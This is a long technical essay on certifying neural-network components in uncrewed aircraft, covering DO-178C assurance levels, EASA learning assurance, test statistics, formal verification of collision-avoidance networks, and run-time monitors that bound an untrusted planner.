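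Dmitriev and colleagues propose that the maker train the network before software development begins and then give the finished model to the programmers as a set of low-level requirements. At level D, the lowest level with any requirements, the standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements, and tests have to cover only the high-level ones. A learned component can therefore meet every level D objective under the existing rules. This helps explain why the first examples in aviation are advisory functions.

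The objectives for low-level requirements apply again at level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a network that reads airport signs and is intended to meet that level. Where ordinary tracing fails, the project relies on a test data set that covers the requirements. It excludes structural coverage on the grounds that the measure is unrepresentative. This is a reasonable engineering judgement, but an authority still has to accept it.

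Together, the clauses on tracing and coverage favour software that people write as explicit rules, and above level D they rule out a neural network unless the authority accepts some other evidence. The industry reached much the same view in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a joint statement of concerns with EUROCAE that compares existing standards with machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its conclusion as being that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. Besides tracing, the statement raises concerns about gaps in training data, unintended behaviour, explanations, and the way a network's statistical errors pass into the conventional systems around it. For example, an autopilot designed for exact waypoints may behave oddly if a network supplies waypoints that are right 99% of the time.

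### Other clauses that act on the design

The draft rules for learned software go no higher than assurance level C. If a bad choice by the planner could be catastrophic according to the hazard assessment, the maker cannot leave that choice to a network alone. Under ARP4754, the main standard for developing aircraft systems, if two independent parts must both fail before a catastrophe can happen, the maker can develop one at level A and the other no lower than level C. The network could then be the level C part, and conventional software that checks its output could be the level A part. The level C limit therefore favours adding a monitor and a backup that can take over from the network.

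Neither EASA nor the FAA will lower a network's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system, but a monitor that stops bad choices from reaching the controls can justify a lower level. This rule favours a separate network with defined inputs and outputs, and excludes one spread through the flight software. The draft standard for machine learning calls such a separate unit a "machine learning constituent", which, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, consists of the model and the processing of its inputs and outputs, which engineers verify as one entity.

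The ban on learning in service rules out aircraft that adjust their own weights in flight. It favours a frozen model, with records showing which version is on board. This has a safety drawback, because an adaptive controller might cope with wing damage that a frozen one was not trained to handle. The maker can still collect data in service, retrain the model on the ground and submit the new version, but every aircraft in the fleet keeps the old fault until that version is installed. The ban is right for now, because without it aircraft would end up using a planner that the authority had not approved.

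EASA expects a maker to qualify its training software only if the maker relies on that software as evidence, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers to limit such reliance. Most makers will presumably treat the training software as untrusted and concentrate on testing the frozen model. They must also show that the model behaves the same after they convert it to run on the aircraft's smaller computer. This requirement favours a simple network that can be converted without changing its behaviour over one that needs a data centre's hardware to give the same answers.

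The requirement for independence between parts has the most direct effect on hardware. DO-178C lets software of different levels share a computer if it is partitioned so that a fault in the planner cannot overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processor time. Partitioning does not protect against bad data that both programs receive. The requirement favours a monitor with its own sensors, power supply and position source. It rules out a monitor that is a second network trained on the same photographs, since both networks would probably fail to recognise the same unusual crowd.

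Explanation requirements affect the choice of components less directly. Bezzecchi and colleagues distinguish explanations for developers and certifiers from explanations for operators. A maker might use a more interpretable model, add heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced a result, or extract approximate rules from the network. Data recording supports these explanations and helps with accident investigations. Explanation requirements therefore favour a decision recorder, an explanation display and simpler models, and count against a planner that outputs only a pair of coordinates.

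Anastacia MacAllister of General Atomics, which sells autonomous military aircraft, describes a similar influence in Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Decisive Shift*. She says the need for explainability can guide the choice of algorithm, the design of the interface and what the system logs. Because she speaks for a supplier, her account is evidence of what suppliers expect their customers to ask for, not of how well the resulting explanations work.

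### Three designs for the invented aircraft

Suppose the maker is choosing among a learned planner alone, the same planner with a monitor, and a conventional search planner. The failure rates below are invented. An unsafe route here is one that crosses an area closed to the aircraft, such as a school during break.

The learned planner weighs weather, traffic, battery use and past deliveries in a way that no engineer wrote down. On its own, it produces one unsafe route per 1,000 flight hours. It would have to meet the tracing and coverage clauses by itself, which limits it to functions whose failure does little harm.

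In the second design, a monitor compares every proposed route with a stored map of closed areas and rejects any route that crosses one. A demand is an occasion on which the planner proposes an unsafe route and the monitor has to catch it. The monitor fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two fail independently, the rate at which an unsafe route gets through is

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000 per flight hour.

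Now suppose that both parts take their position from the same satellite receiver. The receiver is 300 metres out, so the planner draws a route that seems to pass beside the school. The monitor makes the same mistake and approves it. If this fault is present in 1% of demands, the monitor is useless in that 1% however good its software is, and the rate is at least

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per flight hour.

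The demands without the fault add about 1 in 10 million, which hardly changes the total. Sharing one receiver makes failure about a hundred times more likely than the independent calculation suggested.

The 1% is a share of demands, not of flying time. A receiver might be wrong for only a few minutes in a thousand hours and still be wrong in 1% of demands, because a wrong position causes unsafe routes as well as hiding them. A maker who measured only the share of flying time in which the receiver was faulty would underestimate the problem.

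The search planner works like the route finder in a car. It divides the map into small squares, gives each square a penalty based on written rules about population, wind and closed areas, and searches for the path with the lowest total. Engineers can trace each rule to a requirement, and structural coverage measures what it is meant to measure. But the planner can use only the information in its map and rules. Suppose it produces an unsafe route every 500 hours because the map is often out of date.

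The table applies these rates to a fleet that flies 200,000 hours a year, which is 100 aircraft at 2,000 hours each.

| Design | Unsafe routes per flight hour | Unsafe routes per year | Evidence under DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | Adequate only at level D |
| Learned planner and independent monitor | 1 in 10 million | 0.02, or one in 50 years | Conventional for the monitor; new methods for the planner |
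| Learned planner and monitor with a shared receiver | About 1 in 100,000 | About 2 | The same, but the claim of independence fails |
| Search planner | 1 in 500 | 400 | Conventional throughout |

By the same arithmetic, spending money to meet an independence clause improves safety more here than spending it to meet a stricter assurance level for the monitor. Making the monitor's software ten times more reliable while keeping the shared receiver reduces the combined rate by less than 1%. If the engineers instead give the monitor a second source of position, and shared faults drop from 1% of demands to 0.01%, the rate falls to about 2 in 10 million. A second receiver of the same model would help much less, because jamming or a common software fault would affect both.

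The maker could also put the same monitor over the search planner. If the planner and monitor failed independently, the rate would be 2 in 10 million per hour, nearly as good as the learned version's, and the design would be much easier to certify. It is probably the better choice for routes unless the learned planner saves a great deal of battery or time. In either design, the monitor provides most of the safety, as long as its map is current.

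Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that every technique for demonstrating trustworthiness, including monitoring, needs a specification of what the system should do. Engineers can store the boundary of a closed area in a file, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a safe landing field. A monitor can reject fields that are too short or too close to houses on the map, but it cannot check for children in long grass unless it can recognise them, which probably requires another learned component. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands would be hard to believe for such a monitor.

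Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) argue in *Autonomics* that engineers cannot make the next generation of autonomous systems trustworthy just by adding sensors, dedicated safety components and test cases, because the systems will meet conditions that nobody foresaw during development. Their example is a parking robot that may or may not notice a pet asleep under a car. The argument is too pessimistic about routes, where the closed areas are known and a simple check catches nearly every error, but it is fair for landing sites. There, the best the maker can do with present methods is to have conventional software discard the fields that fail a measurable test and let the network choose among the rest. This leaves the network fewer bad fields to choose from, but its final choice is no easier to verify.

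### Separating mission software from flight software

The US Air Force has gone further than most civil authorities by writing a separation between parts of the autonomy software into its specification. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) defines the interfaces for the software on Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters that the service is developing to fly alongside crewed ones. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer supplies "flight autonomy", which performs the primary flight functions, and another company supplies "mission autonomy", which handles tactics and other mission-level tasks.

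The motives are largely commercial. In Taylor's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (2025), Colonel John Dayton describes the approach as "mission autonomy sold separately" and says it will speed up software changes and keep the service from depending on one supplier. He adds that replacing a human-machine interface, which used to take four months, now takes under five hours in the laboratory.

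The Air Force also makes an argument about certification. In July 2026 it published A-GRA together with a companion architecture for mission equipment. *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* claims that separating mission systems from safety-critical ones allows rapid updates to mission software without affecting airworthiness. The 2025 slides make a weaker claim, that A-GRA "minimizes" such effects. They claim "strong isolation" between flight-critical and mission-critical parts only for the companion architecture.

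Flight tests support the claim that one supplier's mission software can replace another's. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports that software from RTX Collins flew on General Atomics' YFQ-42 and software from Shield AI on Anduril's YFQ-44. A news summary on Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the portal for the architecture, describes a YFQ-44A that changed from Shield AI's software to Anduril's during a single flight. This was a good test of the interface because the aircraft had to keep flying while its mission software changed. But it does not show that a bad decision by the mission software would be harmless, and nearly all the accounts come from the Air Force or its contractors.

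A-GRA favours replaceable mission software behind a published interface. It rules out a single network that takes in camera images and moves the control surfaces directly, because such a network has no boundary between mission autonomy and flight autonomy. Someone must still be responsible for the combined system, and Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* notes that the aircraft manufacturers integrate the two.

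The invented aircraft could use the same division for its routes. The autopilot would belong on the flight side and the route planner on the mission side, so the maker could update the planner without producing new evidence for the autopilot. The landing-site function is harder to place because it picks a destination, as mission software does, but a wrong destination can kill someone even if the autopilot flies there perfectly. If the maker divides functions by the kind of decision they make, this one will get the lighter scrutiny given to mission software. The division should be based on the consequences of failure, and the flight side should be able to reject a destination that fails its own checks.

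### Lighter assurance for lower-risk aircraft

A small drone company may find DO-178C too expensive for any of these designs. EUROCAE's *Lower-risk Aviation Applications* describes the gap in European practice. Aircraft in the certified category follow DO-178C and those in the open category need no software standard, but the specific category, where the invented aircraft starts, has no comprehensive standard of its own.

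EUROCAE has been working to fill that gap for some years. It published its reasons for a new standard in *Rationale for a Software Development Assurance Standard for Lower-risk Aviation Applications* (2024). The draft, ED-356, followed on 10 July 2026. According to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026), the draft sets out the minimum development processes and the boundaries of verification but does not prescribe detailed development methods. The target publication date was 30 September 2026.

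A lighter standard could improve safety if it makes protective parts affordable. Suppose fully documenting the monitor would cost more than the rest of the aircraft's software. A company flying over villages at SAIL III might leave the monitor out and argue that the planner is good enough. If approving the monitor's few hundred lines of checking code cost less, the company might keep it. The monitor, the backup and the low-battery rule are all conventional software and would benefit. The learned planner would benefit less, because a shorter list of processes does not make its weights easier to trace.

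Lighter rules may attract more complex technology than they were written for. ASTM's *WK98413* (2026), a work item from an American standards body, records regulators' concern that advanced or complex technologies have begun to appear in "lower-level aircraft", which are exempt from development assurance, and that this may leave a gap. Minimum processes suit a battery rule that an engineer can read in an afternoon, but they become a problem when a company uses them for a planner that no engineer can read. Whether a lighter standard applies should therefore depend on the complexity of the software as well as the number of people under the aircraft.

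### Does documentation crowd out safety?

In the comparison of designs, engineers can trace the search planner's code clearly back to its requirements, but the planner sends aircraft over closed areas twice as often as the learned planner. A company that wants approval quickly will still prefer the search planner. Critics can reasonably say that the specification favors the design that is easier to document over the one that is safer.

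EASA and FAA's *Abstraction Layer* (2023) acknowledges feedback that current standards for software and electronic hardware lack flexibility and "can be prescriptive and burdensome". The agencies reply that no applicant has to use those standards. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) describes DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance "but not the only means". An alternative must provide an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for the individual product.

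*Abstraction Layer* is meant to make alternative standards easier to judge. A task force that EASA and the FAA set up in 2019 examined what each activity in the existing standards achieves and why it is needed, then reduced the answers to 20 criteria, graded over four safety levels. An assessor can use them to examine a standard from another industry without expecting it to copy DO-178C. The task force tried the criteria on a public alternative standard and revised some of them afterwards.

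This reply is weaker than it appears for the invented planner. The criteria expressly exclude machine learning, which the two authorities say raises problems far beyond development assurance. The criteria are also "process-centric", so an alternative standard must still describe a good way of building software. A planner with an excellent flight record but poorly documented development would do no better under them. The FAA is interested in measuring the finished model, which is closer to what the critics want.

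The authorities have a better argument, which is that a flight record is limited evidence. *Managing Trustworthiness in Advanced Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that observing an AI system's behaviour can show people its capabilities but not its limitations. The football match illustrates this, since the small network would have looked excellent over any number of nearly empty fields. The comparison of planners assumed that everyone knew the true failure rates. In practice the maker would have only an estimate from testing, and the learned planner's advantage might disappear the first time it met a crowd, such as at a village summer fair.

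The critics are therefore right mainly about functions with mild, frequent failures. If a bad route only wastes battery, a few months of flying will show which planner is better, and the authority should give that result more weight than requirements tracing. Where failures are rare and deadly, the flight record is too short to show which planner is safer, so the authority has to rely more on evidence about how the software works. The specification may then exclude a learned planner that is actually safer. An applicant who believes this has happened can propose an alternative means of compliance, but must show equivalence for that one product at its own expense.

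## Gathering evidence on the opaque component

A certifier who cannot see how a planner reaches its decisions can still find out what data it was trained on, how often it makes mistakes, and whether it ever breaks a stated rule. Because code coverage provides almost no information about a neural network, the evidence has to come from development records, tests and, in some cases, mathematical proof. The small network that ranked a field with a football match above an empty one is a useful test of these methods, because a good one should detect that fault.

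### Learning assurance, step by step

Learning assurance is EASA's term for planned activities that give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI (2024) arranges these activities in a W-shaped process. Engineers draw ordinary aircraft development as a V, working down from requirements to detailed design and back up through testing. The W joins two Vs. In the left V, developers go from requirements through data to training, and then verify the trained model. In the right V, they convert the model for the aircraft's computer, install it and verify the result. They repeat many steps because they often need more data after a poor test result. All of this is still guidance. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, EASA had yet to respond to comments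 on its first proposed AI rules.

The developers begin with the operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the learned component to work. EASA distinguishes it from the operational domain of the whole system, which may be wider. The invented aircraft might fly day and night, for example, while its landing-site function handles only daylight. The developers set a range for each condition, such as fields 100 to 800 metres long and up to 50 people in view. Some conditions, like brightness or camera blur, matter only to the sensors. The ranges can depend on one another, so a strong crosswind might raise the minimum field length.

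EASA does not prescribe a method for any of this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the conditions in steps from a description of the operation, then listing them in a table with their ranges and distributions. The distributions matter because a range shows only that a crowd of 50 is possible, not how often the aircraft will meet one. For a collision-avoidance system, the method gave a more detailed domain than earlier attempts at the same problem, though a detailed table can still leave out a condition that nobody thought of.

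The domain determines what data the developers need. EASA expects them to set requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, completeness, labelling and protection from corruption. If the domain allows 50 people in view, the training set needs photographs of crowds. A simple count would have shown that the football network's training set had none.

Labels need as much care as photographs. Suppose that experts mark the safe fields in aerial photographs, and one field in 200 has a power line too thin to see from the air. The experts mark those fields as safe, and the network learns to do the same. It does very well in testing because the same experts labelled the test photographs. To find the mistake, the maker needs another source of information, such as the electricity company's maps or visits to a sample of the fields.

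Developers divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, the validation set to compare different settings, and the test set only at the end. If they shuffle all the pictures before dividing them, near-copies end up in both the training set and the test set, because a camera taking two pictures a second photographs the same field many times in one pass. The network can then do well on the test by memorizing particular fields. Dividing the pictures by place and date avoids this. EASA suggests strict independence between the sets for more critical components but might accept some overlap for less critical ones.

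During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on the training set. The evidence from this step is mostly records. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA wants developers to be able to trace each version of a model back through its training to the raw data. Those records might show that every riverside photograph was taken in one dry summer, when the ground was unusually firm, but they can't show why the planner chooses the field by the river.

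The developers then verify the trained model on the test set. They also try unusual cases and make small changes to the inputs to check whether the output stays stable. EASA asks for a quantified limit on generalisation error, which is how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data. Mathematicians have derived such limits from the size and structure of a network, but the limits are often too loose to be useful for large networks. A good test set usually gives a tighter figure, as long as the developers have not already used it to choose between models.

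The last step is to check that the installed model behaves like the trained one. A network usually learns on powerful computers that store numbers precisely, while the aircraft's computer may have to round them. Suppose the trained model scores two landing fields at 6.02 and 5.98. If the aircraft's version rounds to one decimal place, both score 6.0, and the planner may pick whichever comes first in its list. The aircraft could then land in a different field even though neither score changed by more than 0.02. The maker should therefore compare the two versions' final choices as well as their scores.

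*CoDANN II* (2021), a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops learned avionics, lists as a fundamental requirement that moving the model to the aircraft's hardware should not lose any performance guarantees. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to check this by running the model in the integrated system, because they cannot check it on the software or hardware alone. If the maker later changes the processor, it must analyse which earlier evidence still applies.

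### Judging the process or the product

The FAA would rather examine the trained model itself. It has described six characteristics of such a model in meetings with industry, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. The right-hand column of the table gives invented requirements for the landing-site function.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the development data | The network agrees with the experts on 99% of labelled fields |
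| Behaviour | What the model does inside its design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | It never ranks a crowded field above the same field when empty |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | It picks an unsafe field in fewer than 1 in 1,000 new cases |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | The tests support that error rate at 95% confidence |
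| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Slight camera blur does not change the choice |
| Data completeness | Whether the development data cover all valid inputs | The photographs include every size of crowd up to 50 |

The football network would do well on several of these. It could match the labels closely, and its measured error could be low if the test photographs also lacked crowds. Its sensitivity looks fine too, because one extra person never changes the score by more than 1. But beyond a certain crowd size the score moves in the wrong direction, which sensitivity does not detect because it measures only the size of the change. A check of data completeness would reveal that crowds were missing, as would a behavioural test with a crowd, provided somebody thought to run one.

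The argument for judging the product is that a careful process can still produce a bad network. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can give different answers in unfamiliar situations, and only one of them will fly. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a speaker named Ford, who described Collins's approach as verifying each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". He added that pilots care whether a function works and whether it alerts them when it fails. But a network often cannot detect its own failure, as when the football network gives the crowded field a high score with no sign of trouble.

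The committee behind ED-324/ARP6983, the draft standard for machine learning, disputes that its approach neglects the product. In their slides for the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE call the approach performance-based because system-level requirements determine the performance and data quality that developers must achieve. The process is meant to limit development errors and unintended behaviour, with more objectives where a failure would do more harm. However, the committee goes too far when it equates machine learning safety with performance at agreed thresholds. A planner that makes the right choice 99.9% of the time might make nearly all its mistakes at village fairs, where they do the most harm.

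The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because data completeness, which is on the FAA's own list, concerns how the developers built the model. The other measurements also depend on development records. A certifier who does not know where the test photographs came from cannot judge whether a low error rate is meaningful. An authority could do without much of the process paperwork, but it would still need the records showing that the test data were representative and separate from the training data.

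GE engineers tried another approach in a report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026). DAL A means assurance level A, two levels above the draft standard's limit. The report uses "overarching properties", an idea from earlier work on simplifying certification. The applicant argues that the requirements capture what people want from the system, that the system meets them, and that anything else it does is acceptable. The applicant can largely choose how to support this argument. The last property is the hardest to show for a neural network. The football network's bias towards crowds, for example, was not a requirement, and a certifier would have had no reason to look for it. The report concludes that the approach needs further work, so it is not yet a route to certifying a learned level A system.

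### What a run of successful tests can show

Suppose that the maker wants to show that the planner chooses an unsafe route on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing *n* independent flights without a failure would be

0.999 × 0.999 × … = 0.999ⁿ.

A planner with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse has less than a 5% chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure. After that many flights with no failures, the maker can therefore claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The probability that the planner is good enough also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test, so the result does not mean that this probability is 95%.

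The number of failure-free trials needed is about three divided by the target failure rate. A target of 1 failure in 10 million flight hours therefore requires about 30 million hours without a failure. The hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft flies a combined 200,000 hours a year, so the test would take 150 years. Even for the easier target, one failure raises the total needed to support the same claim from 2,995 flights to about 4,740.

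The rate of 1 in 10 million was calculated for a learned planner with an independent monitor. The two parts need much less testing separately than together. About 3,000 hours of testing would support a rate of 1 failure per 1,000 hours for the planner, and about 30,000 simulated demands would support a rate of 1 failure per 10,000 demands for the monitor. The maker can multiply the two rates only if the parts fail independently, and neither test shows whether they do.

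There is even less flight data on landing sites. If a motor stops once in 10,000 flight hours, the whole fleet makes 20 forced landings a year, so collecting 2,995 of them would also take about 150 years. The maker therefore has to rely on simulated emergencies, which a simulator can run by the thousand overnight. These are evidence about real landings only if the simulated fields, weather and camera images resemble real ones closely enough, and the maker needs evidence for that too.

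The arithmetic also assumes that the flights are independent. If the fleet flies the same 30 routes a hundred times each in similar weather, a frozen planner receives nearly the same inputs and makes nearly the same choices, so the 3,000 flights provide much less information than the formula assumes. The arithmetic further assumes that someone recognises every failure. A route across a closed school is easy to detect afterwards from the flight log, but a landing in a field where a child had been playing five minutes earlier may look like a success.

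Another assumption is that the planner stays the same throughout the test. If the maker retrains it after a failure, the count has to restart at zero, and even that may not be enough. Suppose the maker tries ten versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A certifier who sees only the successful test will be misled, which is a good reason to ask for a record of every test, including abandoned ones.

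The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that future flights will resemble the test flights. Suppose that the planner never errs over bare ground but makes an unsafe choice on 1 flight in 50 over snow. If the maker tests it only in summer, it is certain to pass. When winter comes and one flight in ten is over snow, the overall failure rate rises to 1 in 500, twice the limit, even though the software has not changed.

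Including a little snow in the tests does not help much. If 1% of the test flights are over snow, the planner's failure rate is 1 in 5,000 and it has a 55% chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure. In a sense a pass is justified, because the planner meets the limit for that mix of weather, and the claim becomes false only when the mix changes. EASA warned in its 2026 conference paper that learned systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality or model updates.

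The maker could instead test each condition separately, with 2,995 flights over snow alone, but the number of flights soon becomes unmanageable. Five conditions with four settings each, such as four wind strengths, give 1,024 combinations and would need about three million flights. Engineers therefore have to decide which combinations matter, and the certifier has to judge whether they chose well. Flight testing can show that a planner is not very bad in familiar conditions, but it cannot by itself support the very low failure rates that aviation demands for dangerous functions.

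### Proving that a network always obeys a rule

Engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program obeys a rule for every input in a given range, without having to choose test cases. This works on an opaque network because the proof requires only the network's weights, not an explanation of what they mean.

The football network is small enough to check by hand. With *L* again for the field's length in hundreds of metres and *P* for the number of people,

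score = max(0, 2L − P) + max(0, P − 2L).

The rule to check is that a field never scores higher with people in it than when empty. An empty field scores 2L. Each "max" is either on or off, and for each combination of these states the network reduces to a linear formula.

- If P is at most 2L, the score is 2L − P. This is never more than 2L, so the rule holds.
- If P is more than 2L, the score is P − 2L. This exceeds 2L whenever P is more than 4L, so the rule fails.

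For a field 300 metres long, the rule fails when there are more than 12 people. The calculation can therefore identify the failure at a football match even if nobody thought to test that case. If the operational design domain allowed at most four people per 100 metres of field, the maker would also have a proof that the network obeys the rule throughout its domain. The aircraft would then need a way to detect when a crowd had taken it outside that domain.

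Larger networks need software to do this. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Designers of the ACAS X family, to which it belongs, calculate the best advice for each kind of encounter beforehand and store it in a large table. Werner and colleagues explain that the table is difficult to fit on current certified hardware. Researchers therefore trained an experimental set of neural networks to reproduce an early version of the ACAS Xu table in about a thousandth of the space.

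Katz, Barrett and colleagues analysed those networks in *Reluplex* (2017), named after the tool they built for the purpose. Each of the 45 networks had 300 units of the "max" type. Each took five numbers describing the encounter, including the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds, and scored five possible pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

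With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, far too many to check one by one. The tool searched for an input that would break the rule. It treated most of the network as a set of linear equations and split a unit into its on and off cases only when it had to. Many combinations are impossible within the chosen range of inputs, so it could discard huge numbers of them together. If it found an input that broke the rule, the engineers had a specific fault to study, and if it ruled out every case, the rule was proved for the whole range.

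Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on only one. They proved, for example, that the networks tested never advise that no turn is needed when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching within a certain range. They also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when a nearby aircraft approaches from the left. Other properties were false, and in some cases their tool ran out of time. Later tools do most of the same checks much faster.

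Cofer (2023) describes a similar check on a Boeing collision-avoidance network, using Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction when the two are less than 2,750 metres apart. It also revealed an unintended behaviour: the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. The work was part of an effort to improve reinforcement learning, the training method that the draft standard excludes. The proof does not depend on how the network learned, which is a point in favour of the FAA's interest in the finished model.

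These properties do not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because they concern single pieces of advice. An encounter involves many, and each changes the positions from which the next one starts. Bak and Tran studied whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly, and another aircraft that flies straight. Even under these generous assumptions, they found encounters that ended in a collision. They tested an experimental prototype, not the system that regulators have standardised, but their result shows that a network can satisfy sensible rules for each decision and still fail to prevent a collision.

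Werner and colleagues reported in February 2026 that networks alone do not compress the ACAS X table without loss. Their hybrid, Safety Net, combines the network with other stored data so that the result is correct but still takes up less memory than the table. This is a convincing solution for collision avoidance, because the original table gives the right answer for every entry and engineers can check the hybrid against all of them. The invented maker has no such table of correct landing fields.

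Camera images are a further difficulty. The proof about the football network assumes the number of people is correct, so it is useless if the camera misses half the crowd. To include the camera, an engineer must state the rule in terms of pixels, and nobody can write a formula that covers every picture of a child in long grass. Current methods can prove narrower claims about image networks, such as that slightly brightening one photograph does not change the answer. Even a valid proof may not apply to the aircraft if the aircraft's computer rounds numbers differently.

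*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA research report on work completed in 2024, reviews current methods and finds that it is still unclear how to certify such systems with confidence. For the landing-site function, proof seems most useful for the part that ranks fields from measured quantities, such as length, slope and distance from houses. For that part, the maker can state rules that any sensible ranking should obey and check that they hold for every value in the domain. Evidence for the part that extracts those quantities from images will still come mainly from testing.

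### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA has already accepted such evidence for one learned function, Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser, Recommended Cruise Level. The adviser is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

Collins described the network and its operational design domain, how it collected and selected the data, and which training tools and settings it used. It also reported test results for accuracy and reliability against the function's requirements. The resulting issue paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Collins's evidence covers much of what learning assurance requires, although Collins produced it under the FAA's project-by-project approach.

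The agreement is a weak precedent for an aircraft that acts on its own output. A pilot who accepts a poor altitude will normally just burn more fuel, whereas the landing-site function sends its choice straight to the autopilot. Suppose both networks make a dangerous suggestion once in 1,000 uses, and a pilot rejects 95% of them. The pilot's aircraft acts on a dangerous suggestion once in 20,000 uses, while the unmanned aircraft does so once in 1,000. The same test results would therefore justify much less confidence in the unmanned aircraft.

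Test cases for landing fields are also more expensive, because no older algorithm can supply the right answers and each field needs an expert, a survey or a trustworthy simulation instead. A landing function whose failure could kill someone would belong above level D. At those levels, the maker would have to replace the objectives that a network cannot meet with alternatives that the FAA has not yet accepted.

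The hypothetical planner's ordinary route suggestions are a closer match, since the operator has about a minute to reject one. But a pilot can check a suggested altitude against the aircraft's performance tables, while the operator sees only a line on a map and has other aircraft to watch. The maker would have to measure how often this operator catches bad suggestions and could not assume the rate is 95%.

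Better evidence for the landing-site function would come from flights on which the planner recommends fields without acting on them. The maker could survey each field afterwards and record whether a landing there would have been safe. The planner could make a recommendation every few minutes, so the maker would not have to wait for motors to fail. The maker would still need about 3,000 independent recommendations, all of them safe, to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are unsafe, and about 3,000 more to support the same claim over snow.

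## Bounding the opaque component with a monitor and a backup

Even after tests and proofs, the maker may have a planner that is probably good but not good enough to trust over a village. The maker can then design the aircraft to limit the harm from the planner's mistakes. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted function during flight and hands control to a trusted backup when the aircraft gets close to a limit. The monitor needs only the aircraft's position and motion, and sometimes the planner's latest command, so it works the same way whether the planner is opaque to its designer or written in readable code. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as emerging as the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems.

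### The parts of the design

The idea predates most learned avionics. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the "Simplex architecture", a term that Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Lui Sha used for aerospace in 2001. In Simplex, a simple controller that engineers can verify protects the system from a high-performance one they cannot verify, an approach Sha called "using simplicity to control complexity".

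ASTM turned the idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls the untrusted part a "complex function". This can be a neural network or a car component with no aviation paperwork.

Four trusted parts surround the complex function. The input manager checks incoming data, first for impossible values and then for measurements that contradict each other. If the invented aircraft's position from the satellite receiver jumps 300 metres in a tenth of a second, the input manager can reject the reading, because an aircraft flying at 25 m/s could not have moved that far. A slow drift to the same error is much harder to catch. The safety monitor uses the checked data to detect whether the aircraft is heading into danger. The switch passes on commands from exactly one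 source at a time, either the planner or the recovery function. The recovery function is the backup that flies the aircraft when the monitor selects it.

The monitor uses two lines. The outer line is the limit itself, such as the edge of a closed area. The inner line is the trigger threshold, where the monitor takes control from the planner. Between them, the recovery function tries to bring the aircraft back inside the inner line, or at least to keep it from reaching the outer one. If the aircraft crosses the outer line, the run-time assurance has failed, even if nobody is hurt.

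The hazard assessment determines how rigorously the maker must develop the trusted parts. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain that these parts need the assurance level that the complex function would have needed without them. If a bad route could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch, the input manager and the recovery function must all meet level A. This is expensive, but it is feasible because they are short conventional programs.

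The maker can also improve the planner later without starting again, since the monitor's guarantees do not depend on how the planner works. ASTM lists this as a benefit, but acknowledges that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions when it wrote the standard. Following F3269 gives an applicant a well-organised argument, but the authority still decides whether to accept it.

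### Finding the switching boundary

The designers first state the limit as something the aircraft can measure. They would replace "Do not endanger the school" with "Stay outside this outline on the map," because the monitor can calculate the distance to the outline.

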